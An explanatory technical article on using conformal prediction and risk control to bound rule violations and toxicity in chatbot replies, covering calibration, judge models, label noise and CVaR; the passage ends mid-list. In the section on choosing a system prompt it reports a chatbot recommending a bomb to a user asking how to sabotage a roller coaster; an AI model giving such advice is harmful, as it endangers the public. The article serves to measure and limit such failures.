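# Conformal guarantees for language model outputs beyond factual accuracy: properties, sets of responses and exchangeability

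## How conformal calibration produces a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to the output of a predictive model. The methods don't require knowledge of how the model works internally. They use a sample of past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold that keeps the chance of a chosen error below a level the user picks. This guarantee depends on an assumption about how the next case relates to the sample. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s. Statisticians have since extended it to many kinds of error, and other researchers have applied it to language models.

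For example, a company might run a customer-service chatbot that must not give legal advice. The chatbot sometimes breaks this rule, and the company will accept violations on at most 5% of prompts. A separate scoring model rates each draft reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for drafts that look more like violations. The system withholds any draft that scores 1 − λ or more and sends a standard refusal instead, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. A higher λ makes the filter stricter, and at λ = 1 the system withholds every draft and never breaks the rule. The company wants the smallest λ that keeps violations within the limit, because a stricter filter also blocks good replies.

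The scoring model's ratings are not trustworthy probabilities, so the operator cannot determine the right λ from them alone. Instead, the operator collects 999 prompts that nobody used to train either model, asks people to mark which of the draft replies break the rule, and chooses λ from the results. This sample is called the calibration set. The difficulty is choosing λ so that the 5% also holds for the next prompt, and being clear about the sense in which it holds.

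### Split conformal prediction

The oldest version of the answer concerns labels. Suppose for a moment that the operator only wants a classifier to sort replies into categories (acceptable, legal advice, insult and so on) and wants to know how far to trust it. Split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, has four steps:

1. Fix a score that is large when a label fits a case badly, for instance one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
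2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where α is the error rate the user accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is at most q̂. This collection is the prediction set.

If q̂ is 0.83, the set contains every category to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 17%. The set has one category when a reply is easy to classify and several when it is doubtful. The claim is that the set contains the true category with probability at least 95%.

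That claim depends on one assumption, exchangeability. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) defines variables as exchangeable when, for any collection of values they might take, every ordering of those values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed set of logged prompts, although these are not independent. A stream of prompts whose distribution changes over time is not exchangeable.

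The proof ranks the new case's score among the 999 calibration scores, assuming at first that no two scores are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at most the 950th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 950 or lower, which has probability 950/1,000. For n calibration scores, the probability is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase the probability.

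A poor classifier gives large, uninformative sets, but they still contain the true label as often as claimed, because the argument doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate. The classifier must be trained on data other than the calibration set. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so if it were trained on the calibration set, the new case's score would tend to rank too high. The earlier "full" form of the method avoids this problem by retraining the model for every candidate label, which takes much more computation, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The calibration set must also be large enough. At α = 0.05, if it has fewer than 19 cases, no score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the method has to return every label.

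Step 4 does not work directly on a chatbot's replies because there are too many possible texts to list. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) solve this by splitting a GPT-4 answer into separate claims and deleting the least certain ones. They use a conformal threshold to decide which claims to delete, so that the remaining claims are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. On the question-answering benchmark FActScore, this raised the share of fully correct outputs from about 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims.

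The rank argument also applies to failures other than false claims. For the rule about legal advice, each calibration prompt's score is the smallest λ at which the system's output follows the rule. If λ is set to the 950th smallest of these scores, the next output follows the rule with probability at least 95%.

### Conformal risk control

Many failures vary in degree. A reply may contain one offending sentence out of ten, and the operator may care about that fraction. The general form of the problem therefore uses a loss, a bounded number that measures how badly one output fails. The risk is the mean loss over the population of prompts, and the user sets a limit α on it. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the risk is the violation rate.

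Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a rule for this setting. Write R̂(λ) for the mean loss on the n calibration prompts at setting λ, and B for the largest loss possible. The rule picks the smallest λ with

(n/(n+1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α. In the operator's case, B = 1, n = 999 and α = 0.05. If V calibration prompts still end in a violation at setting λ, the left side equals (V + 1)/1,000, so V can be at most 49. This agrees with split conformal prediction, where 49 of the 999 scores lie above the 950th. For example, if 120 of the draft replies broke the operator's rule, the operator raises λ until the filter catches 71 of them.

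The term B/(n+1) accounts for the new prompt, whose loss is unknown and is therefore set to B, the largest possible value. If the operator could observe this loss, they could choose λ′, the smallest setting at which the mean loss over all n + 1 prompts is at most α. This λ′ depends on the collection of prompts and not on their order. Given the collection, the new prompt is equally likely to be any member of it, so its expected loss at λ′ is the mean loss over the collection, which is at most α. The operator cannot compute λ′, but any λ that keeps the mean loss at or below α with the new loss set to B also does so with the true loss. The chosen setting λ̂ is therefore at least as large as λ′. If the loss never rises with λ, the loss at λ̂ is no larger than the loss at λ′, so the new prompt's expected loss at λ̂ is also at most α.

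The extra term makes no difference at n = 999, since 50 violations would already exceed 5% of 999, but it matters in small samples. With 20 calibration prompts, the extra term means that no violations are allowed. An operator who only required an observed rate of at most 5% would allow one, and the next prompt would then break the rule with probability 2/21, or 9.5% (by the same ranking argument, with no ties).

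Most of the theorem's conditions are mild. The loss must have an upper bound and be right-continuous, meaning that at any jump it takes the value from the stricter side. The strictest setting must also bring every prompt's loss to α or below, which can be ensured by having that setting return a fixed refusal that never breaks the rule. Calibration also doesn't make the setting much stricter than necessary. For independent draws and a non-negative loss with no fixed jumps, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), which is 4.8% in the example. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the fraction of polyp pixels missed and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

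Text systems can violate monotonicity, the requirement that no prompt's loss rises as λ rises. A filter that only withholds replies satisfies it, but a system that rewrites replies more heavily at stricter settings may not, because a rewrite can introduce a new violation. Without monotonicity, the rule can fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. They restore the guarantee by replacing each prompt's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any stricter setting, but the result is very conservative unless the original loss was nearly monotone. Another option is to smooth only the average loss curve and leave each prompt's loss unchanged, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the guarantee for this method holds only in the limit of large samples.

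A more promising approach starts from the proof, which *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits into two steps. The first shows that monotonicity makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that leaving a prompt out of the calibration does not raise the loss on that prompt. The second shows that stability implies risk control. A threshold rule that is stable for some other reason could therefore control risk without monotonicity.

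### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

The 5% so far is an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the next prompt, but an operator usually draws the calibration set only once. Some calibration sets contain unusually few hard prompts and make λ too lenient, while others make it too strict. The theorem guarantees the 5% only on average across calibration sets.

For independent draws without ties, the filter's true violation rate follows an exact Beta distribution across calibration sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues derive its parameters from the ranks alone. For the operator, the distribution is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets give a filter whose true violation rate is above 5%, though most of these exceed it only slightly. The guarantee therefore does not mean that a particular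 filter breaks the rule on at most 5% of prompts.

Vovk's original setting avoids this problem. Shafer and Vovk describe predictions made in sequence, where the true label arrives after each prediction and is added to the data for the next. Successive errors are then independent, so the long-run error rate settles at the stated level. A chatbot operator who calibrates only once doesn't get this averaging, because every later reply passes through the same filter, even if that filter is too lenient.

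*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for the particular filter that calibration produces. The user picks a failure probability δ as well as α, and the method returns a setting λ whose true risk is at most α, except with probability δ over the draw of the calibration set. For each λ, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk, a number that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. It then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below α both at that λ and at every stricter setting.

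Because the risk is monotone in λ, the method can search through many values of λ with a bound that is valid for only one value at a time. Let λ* be the setting at which the true risk falls to exactly α (assuming, for simplicity, that the risk is continuous in λ). The method fails only if it picks a value more lenient than λ*, which requires the bound at λ* to be below α. This happens with probability at most δ.

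The bound determines how far below α the observed violation rate must be. With n = 999 and α = δ = 0.05, the textbook form of Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), about 3.9 percentage points, to the observed rate, and so allows only 11 violations. The sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows 35. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the number of violations has a binomial distribution, so there is an exact bound, which Bates and colleagues say one should always use in that case. It allows 38, because if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 999 would contain 38 or fewer violations less than 5% of the time, but 39 or fewer more than 5% of the time. For graded losses, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little.

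So the operator's allowance drops from 49 violations to 38, and the average true violation rate from 5% to 3.9%, but at most one calibration set in twenty yields a filter over the limit. This seems better for someone who will calibrate once and then leave the filter running. The allowance also becomes less strict with more data, rising to roughly 4.6% of the calibration set with about 10,000 prompts. However, the confidence bounds here require a stronger assumption, that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone does not make a sample's quantiles approach the true ones as the sample grows.

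*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes the monotonicity requirement by treating the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. A setting could combine a filter threshold with a sampling temperature and a choice of system prompt, and such combinations have no obvious order from lenient to strict. The user lists the candidate settings in advance. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α, and the calibration data give a p-value, which bounds the chance of observing a loss that low if the hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence that the setting's risk is at most α.

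Testing many candidates raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck, so the method needs a correction that keeps the probability of any false pass at or below δ. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0005, which under an exact binomial test allows at most 28 violations in 999. Another option is to fix an order before looking at the data, test each candidate in turn at the full level δ, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe candidate can enter the list only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Each candidate may then have up to 38 violations, as before, but a bad order can end the search before it reaches the useful candidates.

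With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings that pass are safe. The operator can therefore choose any of them, for example the one that refuses least often on the same 999 prompts. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

### What a marginal guarantee leaves open

All of these guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over prompts, not for each prompt or kind of prompt. The failure probability δ does not change this, because it concerns the calibration set, and the bounded risk is still an average over the whole population. Suppose one prompt in ten concerns an eviction, and the filtered chatbot gives legal advice on half of those and never otherwise. The overall violation rate is 5%, so the operator's guarantee holds, but it does not protect tenants facing eviction, for whom the rate is 50%.

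If the kinds of prompt are few and known in advance, a separate threshold for each one solves the problem, provided each has enough calibration prompts. A guarantee for every individual prompt is much harder to get. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when no single input has positive probability, any method whose prediction sets are valid at every input, for every possible distribution, must include each conceivable answer with probability at least 1 − α. Such a method does no better than returning all answers most of the time and none otherwise. It has to allow for a rare exception at every input, because a sample of n cases would almost certainly miss one. The theorem does not strictly apply to text prompts, which are discrete, but long prompts hardly ever repeat, and a calibration set gives little information about exceptions it does not contain.

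The percentage also applies to the procedure as a whole and not to any one output. Shafer and Vovk give the example of a classifier with two possible labels. A prediction set that contains both labels is certain to be right and an empty one is certain to be wrong, so 95% no longer gives fair betting odds once the set is known. Similarly, the chatbot's refusals never break the rule, so all the violations occur in the replies it sends. If the filter withholds 60% of drafts and the overall violation rate is 5%, then 12.5% of the replies that customers read break the rule.

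The limit also doesn't apply to a run of prompts taken together. If the calibration set is large, the prompts are independent and the filter's failure rate is right at the limit α, the chance that all m outputs keep the rule is close to (1 − α)^m. With α = 0.05 and twenty prompts, that is about 36%, so the chatbot will more likely than not give legal advice at least once.

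## Turning a property of text into a loss

Conformal risk control needs a number for every output, and a rule such as "no legal advice" doesn't supply one. The operator first has to choose the property that outputs should have, who or what scores it, the scale of the score, and the setting that makes violations rarer but outputs less useful. These choices must come before anyone looks at the calibration results. If the operator finds too many failures and loosens the scoring rules until enough of the calibration replies pass, the rules are fitted to those 999 prompts, and replies to new prompts may well fail more often.

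The table shows how an operator might make these choices for four properties (the entries are illustrations).

| Property | Scorer | Loss | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | People or a classifier | A rating from 0 to 1, or 1 above a cut-off | Threshold of a filter |
| No legal advice | People with written guidelines, or a language model | 1 for a violation, otherwise 0 | Threshold of a filter |
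| Valid JSON | A parser | 1 if parsing fails, otherwise 0 | Number of attempts before a fallback |
| At most 200 words | A word counter | Share of the words beyond the limit | Length at which the system cuts the reply |

A program can check the last two exactly. JSON is a text format for exchanging data between programs, and a parser either accepts a string or rejects it. When such a check takes little compute, the system can run it on every output before sending, and the property needs no conformal guarantee. For example, the system can draw up to ten drafts, send the first one that parses, and send a fixed, valid error message if none does. Every output is then valid JSON, whatever prompts arrive. Calibration can still help with the uncertainty about how often customers get the error message. The loss is 1 when a prompt ends in the error message, and the setting is the number of attempts.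 Exact checks cover only form, so a valid JSON object can still contain the wrong customer's address, and a reply cut at 200 words can omit the sentence that mattered.

Deciding whether a text is toxic or gives legal advice takes judgement. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether "landlords usually have to give written notice" is general information or legal advice, so the operator has to write guidelines and decide how to combine votes. The guarantee then concerns the verdicts that such annotators would reach under those guidelines.

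The scale also affects what the limit means. If the loss is a toxicity rating between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.05 could come from 50 replies in 1,000 rated 1 and the rest rated 0, or from all 1,000 rated 0.05. Most operators would find the first case much worse. Limiting the mean does restrict bad replies somewhat, because with a mean of 0.05 at most 10% of replies can rate 0.5 or higher. An operator who cares mainly about bad replies can instead count ratings above a cut-off, or limit a summary of the worst losses such as CVaR, the mean loss beyond a chosen quantile.

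None of these losses measures usefulness, so the operator has to track the cost of a stricter setting separately.

### Properties that appear only across prompts

Some properties can only be judged by comparing replies. Suppose a chatbot should treat tenants equally whatever their names. Checking this requires at least two replies, because a violation is a difference between them.

*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) uses ideas from property testing to handle properties of this kind. Property testing is a branch of computer science that studies how to tell from a few queries whether a large object has a property or is far from having it. The paper defines a property P as the set of all functions from inputs to outputs that behave as desired. A model satisfies P if it is in the set.

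The method widens each numerical prediction f(x) into an interval from f(x) − λ⁻ to f(x) + λ⁺. These intervals form a band around the model. The band accommodates P if at least one function in P stays inside the band at every input. It is ε-far from P if every function in P falls outside the band on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

A proximity-oblivious tester is a randomised check that queries the band at a few inputs and accepts or rejects it. It always accepts a band that accommodates P, and it rejects an ε-far band with probability at least ρ(ε), the detection probability. It is called proximity-oblivious because it runs the same way whatever ε is. To test whether predictions are unaffected by a certain feature, for instance, the tester draws an input, replaces that feature with a random value, and rejects if the band's intervals at the original and modified inputs don't overlap. Overman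 and colleagues derive ρ(ε) = ε² for this tester, treating the replaced feature as independent of the others.

The loss is 1 if the tester rejects at a calibration point and 0 if it accepts. Wider bands lead to fewer rejections, so the loss never rises with λ⁻ or λ⁺, and conformal risk control can choose the band. Then, for any ε with ρ(ε) > α, the probability that the chosen band is ε-far from P is at most α/ρ(ε).

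To prove the bound, let p be the probability, over calibration sets, that the chosen band is ε-far. When the band is ε-far, the tester rejects at the next input with probability at least ρ(ε), so the expected loss is at least p·ρ(ε). Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss at or below α, so p·ρ(ε) ≤ α and hence p ≤ α/ρ(ε).

With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the bound is 25%. To lower it, Overman and colleagues propose calling the tester several times on independent samples and rejecting if any call rejects. Five calls raise the detection probability to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and reduce the bound to about 7.4%. But each calibration point then uses five samples, so 999 samples give only 199 points.

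Lowering α seems to work better. At α = 0.05, the five-call version allows 9 rejecting batches among 199. A single-call version with α = 0.01 allows 9 rejections among 999 and gives nearly the same band, because most rejecting batches contain only one rejection. The single-call version's bound is 0.01/0.2, or 5%.

These figures also depend on a high threshold for "far". If ρ(ε) = ε², a detection probability of 0.2 requires ε ≈ 0.45, so the bound applies only to bands that every compliant function leaves on more than 45% of inputs. For ε = 0.1, the detection probability is 0.01. Even a 25% bound then requires α = 0.0025, which allows one rejection in 999.

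The experiments use tabular regression, where a model predicts a number from a row of measurements. One dataset has 9,568 records from a power plant, and the desired property is that predicted output never rises as exhaust vacuum rises. Overman and colleagues trained a standard tree-based model without this constraint, and the tester rejected it 75% of the time. After calibration at α = 0.1, the rejection rate was 10%. They also turned the band back into single predictions by shifting the model's output up at low vacuum and down at high vacuum, which raised the mean squared error from 10.19 to 10.47. A model trained with the constraint had an error of 16.21 but satisfied the property completely. Overman and colleagues call their method's advantage in accuracy fortuitous, and on a dataset about concrete the constrained model had the lower error (22.44 against 24.18).

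Under the theorem, some compliant function is likely to lie mostly inside the band, but there is no guarantee that any output the system produces is compliant. Suppose a chatbot gives each tenant's request an urgency score from 0 to 100, and the score should not depend on the tenant's name. The tester swaps the name in a logged prompt and compares the two intervals. If calibration sets λ⁻ = λ⁺ = 3 and the scores are 50 and 56, the intervals touch at 53 and the tester accepts, even though the scores for the two names differ by six points.

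Free text has no obvious counterpart to a band, so the method is hard to apply to ordinary replies. An operator could instead treat each pair of prompts as one calibration example, with a loss of 1 if annotators find that the two replies differ in substance. Ordinary conformal risk control would then limit the rate of such pairs directly, provided the system has a setting that reliably reduces that rate, such as a threshold for sending a standard reply to both prompts.

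### When a scoring model supplies the labels

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so operators often use a scoring model to label the calibration outputs. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on what the loss measures. However, the guarantee then applies to the rate at which the scoring model flags outputs, and actual harm may be more or less common.

Two error rates connect the flagged rate to the true rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the scoring model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true violation rate is r, the flagged rate is

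FPR + (TPR − FPR)·r.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate. The formula also works in reverse, and the table shows the true rate that corresponds to a flagged rate of 5%.

| Violations flagged (TPR) | Acceptable outputs flagged (FPR) | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 0% | 6.3% |
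| 60% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 1% | 6.8% |
| 60% | 3% | 3.5% |

Missed violations make the certificate understate the risk of a violation, and false alarms make it overstate that risk. The two errors can cancel, but an operator has no reason to expect them to.

The relevant TPR is the one on outputs that pass the filter, which may be much lower than the TPR on drafts. In the legal-advice chatbot example, 120 of the 999 drafts broke the rule. Suppose the scoring model flags 90 of them, misses 30 and raises no false alarms. Calibration at 5% allows 49 flagged violations to remain, so the filter must remove 41 of the 90. If it removes the same proportion of the 30 missed violations, a total of about 65 violations remain, or 6.5%. But the filter also relies on a score, which may miss the same violations, especially if the score and the flags come from similar models. If the filter removes none of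 the missed violations, 79 remain, or 7.9%.

The worst arrangement is to use the same model to filter drafts and to score outputs. If the filter withholds exactly the drafts that the scoring model would flag, no flagged outputs remain, and calibration can support a limit as low as (0 + 1)/1,000 = 0.1%. The 30 violations that the model misses still reach customers, so the true rate is 3%.

### Checking the scoring model against people

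The usual remedy is to have people label a small sample and use it to estimate the scoring model's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* tests whether a system's true failure rate is below α using a few human labels and many machine labels. It estimates the scoring model's true and false positive rates on the human-labelled outputs, uses them to convert α into a limit on the share of outputs flagged, and then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a similar correction to accuracy figures and adds confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty from both the human-labelled and machine-labelled samples.

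The correction still requires human labels. Suppose α = 0.05, TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.02, with 10,000 machine labels and 500 human labels, 25 of which mark violations. The converted limit on the flagged rate is 5.9%. At a 5% significance level, the allowance for uncertainty lowers this limit to about 4.6%, which corresponds to a true rate of 3.4%. A direct test on the 500 human labels, using the same kind of approximation, also requires an observed rate below about 3.4%. The 10,000 machine labels add almost nothing here because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating TPR and FPR on the small human-labelled sample.

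Feng and colleagues found the same pattern on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. The combined test was more powerful than the direct one when the scoring model was good, but could be less powerful otherwise. The rate of false certification stayed near its 5% target in all these experiments. The theorem behind the test is less exact than a conformal guarantee because its error term vanishes only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be less precise when failures are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses the same estimation problem by adding constraints to a maximum-likelihood fit.

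A cruder check avoids estimating TPR. The true violation rate is at most the flagged rate plus the share of outputs with violations that the scoring model missed. After choosing a setting, the operator can draw 300 fresh outputs that the scoring model passed and have people review them. If the reviewers find no violations, the missed share is below 1% with 95% confidence. A limit of 4% on the flagged rate then supports a limit of 5% on the true rate. If the calibration also has a 5% chance of failing, the limit on the true rate fails with probability at most 10%.

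Another approach uses the scoring model's verdict only where it is likely to match people's. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) apply this in *Trust or Escalate* to pairwise comparisons, where a language model picks the better of two responses. The model's verdict is used only if its confidence is at least λ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, a verdict that is used matches the human one with probability at least 1 − α. They choose λ by the fixed-order testing of Learn Then Test, from the strictest threshold down, with an exact binomial bound on the disagreement rate.

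The guarantee holds for any confidence measure, but a poor one leaves most pairs undecided. The probabilities that models stated were overconfident, even for GPT-4. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the model with examples of past choices from several annotators, one annotator at a time, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. To save money, Jung and colleagues run a cheap model first and pass the pair to a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is low.

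Each experiment used 500 human-labelled pairs for calibration, with δ = 0.1, and was repeated over 1,000 random splits. On a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method decided 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. Using GPT-4 alone and trusting its stated confidence met the target in only 42% of splits. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the method decided 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of splits.

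These results concern preferences and may not carry over to labeling violations. Agreement is a weak standard when violations are rare. If 5% of outputs break the rule, a scoring model that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time and has a TPR of zero. Jung and colleagues also found that people disagreed more on the pairs the method left undecided, where the majority view had 81.5% support on average, compared with 90.2% on the decided pairs. People still have to label such cases, because if the operator drops them, the calibration set no longer resembles the prompts that customers send.

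More recent work extends the approach to verdicts on single answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bounds the error rate among the answers that a scoring model grades, and lets the model search the web before abstaining. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also guarantees agreement with people, but cautions that this does not certify correctness.

### Errors in the human labels

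Human labels also contain mistakes, and several papers report that conformal methods tolerate them. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, 2024) calibrated an image classifier with labels from a single annotator, who differed from the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. The prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target. They attribute this to random mistakes usually spreading the labels out, which makes the calibration scores larger and the threshold more conservative.

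Experiments with language models show the same effect. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for pairwise comparisons with abstention, kept its error rate below the 10% limit even when 20% of the calibration labels were randomly flipped, though it decided fewer cases. The drop in decided cases can be severe. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels reduced the share of questions the system answered from 84.9% to 8.5%. The paper calls this graceful degradation and considers it valuable for high-stakes uses.

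That reassurance depends on the kind of noise. Random flips affect acceptable outputs and violations at the same rate, so when acceptable outputs are far more numerous, the flips add more false violations than they remove true ones. With a true violation rate of 5%, flipping 10% of labels at random raises the recorded rate to 14%, which makes calibration much stricter. If annotators instead overlook one violation in ten and make no other mistakes, the recorded rate falls to 4.5% and calibration becomes too lenient. Overlooking seems the more likely error when violations are rare and subtle. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work on label noise, included a simulation of this kind. Coverage fell when 5% of labels changed from the rarest classes to the most common one, but rose to about 94% when the same share changed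 at random.

Corrections exist, but they need information about the noise. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage gap when label flips are uniform and their rate is known. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya, 2025), also for classification, estimates the threshold that clean labels would have given.

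Annotators' mistakes also distort the checks on a scoring model, because the estimated TPR and FPR then measure its agreement with the annotators rather than its accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the true rates if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the scoring model's, given the true label. Independence is doubtful for a rule like the one about legal advice, because the annotators and the model could both easily miss advice presented as a friendly anecdote.

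## Limiting toxic and unsafe responses

Most chatbot replies are usually harmless, but a few have very high toxicity scores. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies, of which 90 score 0.01 for toxicity, 8 score 0.2 and 2 score 0.9. The mean is 0.043, which satisfies a limit of 0.05 on the mean even though two replies are severely toxic.

### Measuring the worst losses

Finance has two standard measures for this problem. The value at risk (VaR) at level β is the β-quantile of the losses, the smallest value that at least a share β of them do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the largest 1 − β share of the losses. For the 100 replies, VaR at 0.9 is 0.01, because 90 of them score 0.01. CVaR at 0.9 is the mean of the ten highest scores, (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9)/10 = 0.34.

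VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond the quantile are. If the ten worst replies all scored 1, VaR at 0.9 would still be 0.01, while CVaR would rise to 1. VaR can also jump when β changes slightly. In this example, it rises from 0.01 at β = 0.9 to 0.2 at β = 0.91. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on a violation rate. VaR at 0.925 is at most 0.05 exactly when at most 7.5% of replies score above 0.05, so an operator can enforce this limit by giving every reply above 0.05 a loss of 1 and every other reply a loss of 0, then keeping the mean loss at or below 0.075.

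CVaR adds information only when the loss is graded. If every loss is 0 or 1 and the violation rate r is below 1 − β, CVaR is r/(1 − β).

Conformal risk control limits a mean over prompts. CVaR is not such a mean, because which replies count as the worst depends on all the others. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that gets around this:

CVaR = min over c of [ c + (mean of (L − c)₊)/(1 − β) ].

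Here L is the loss, and (L − c)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds c, or 0 if it doesn't. For the 100 replies, the minimum is at c = 0.01, where the mean of (L − c)₊ is 0.033 and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.033/0.1 = 0.34.

For any c, CVaR is at most c + m/(1 − β), where m is the mean excess of the loss over c. An operator can therefore limit CVaR by fixing c in advance and limiting m. With β = 0.9 and c = 0.05, for example, a mean excess of at most 0.02 keeps CVaR at or below 0.05 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.25. Because the excess is an ordinary bounded loss, conformal risk control can enforce the limit on its mean in finite samples, provided that stricter settings never raise a loss. A badly chosen c makes the filter stricter than necessary but doesn't invalidate the CVaR limit.

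### How much data a rare harm requires

For severe harms, an operator may want a limit far below 5%. Suppose the loss is 1 for a dangerous reply and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.1%. Even with no dangerous replies in the calibration set, conformal risk control requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so the operator needs at least 999 calibration examples.

A guarantee for the particular filter that calibration produces requires more examples. To limit the violation rate to 0.1% with δ = 0.05, the operator needs 2,995 examples without a violation, because 0.999^2,995 is just below 0.05. If there is one violation, the operator needs roughly 4,700 examples. With only 999 examples and no violations, the operator can guarantee a limit of about 0.3%.

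Even a good filter can easily fail at these minimum sample sizes. If a setting's true violation rate is 0.05%, half the limit, there is a 78% chance of at least one violation among 2,995 examples. The operator then has to choose a stricter setting or collect more data. False alarms by a scoring model also matter more when the limit is this low, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would reach it by itself.

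### Choosing a system prompt

Besides filtering, an operator can reduce toxic replies by changing the system prompt, the instructions it adds to every customer's message. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for selecting system prompts with a guarantee about the losses they produce.

The operator writes a list of candidate system prompts, generates replies to a validation set with each one, and scores the replies. For each candidate, the method then computes an upper bound on the quantile function of the loss, which gives VaR at every level. With high probability, this bound holds at all levels at once. Its value at β therefore bounds VaR at that level, and its average from β to 1 bounds CVaR. The same curve bounds all such measures without further correction, but testing several candidates still requires dividing δ among them.

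The method returns every candidate whose bound is within the limit. As with Learn Then Test, the operator can then use the same validation data to pick the most helpful of these candidates.

The main chatbot experiment used Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Zollo and colleagues tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, supplied the loss, and a separate reward model rated helpfulness. They required the 92.5th percentile of the loss (VaR at 0.925) to be at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05.

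The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit on held-out queries, while the most helpful prompt that passed the test stayed within it. The two prompts differed only in a few words of general encouragement, to be friendly in one and to be kind and spread positivity in the other. With the first prompt, in the reply at the 0.925 quantile, the chatbot recommended a bomb to a user who asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, but it refused the same request with the second. This difference would have been hard to predict from reading the prompts, so it is worth testing them.

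The requirement was also demanding, since a simple binomial test of the same condition, with δ divided equally among the 20 candidates, would allow only about 220 of the 3,500 replies (6.3%) to score above 0.05. But because the experiment used VaR, it did not limit how toxic the worst 7.5% of replies could be. An operator concerned about bomb-making advice would do better to limit either CVaR or the rate of replies that score above a much higher cut-off.

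The method can also return no system prompt if none of the candidates is good enough. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the operator should then improve the model before deploying it. The guarantee doesn't cover each individual user, but they extend it to cases where the validation queries have a different distribution from real ones.

### Filtering several candidate replies

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply CVaR to a filter. Their method assumes that human ratings define the harm, but that only a machine score is available when the system runs. It has five steps:

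1. For each calibration prompt, sample a set of candidate replies and have people rate them all.
2. For a cut-off t, keep the candidates whose machine score is below t.
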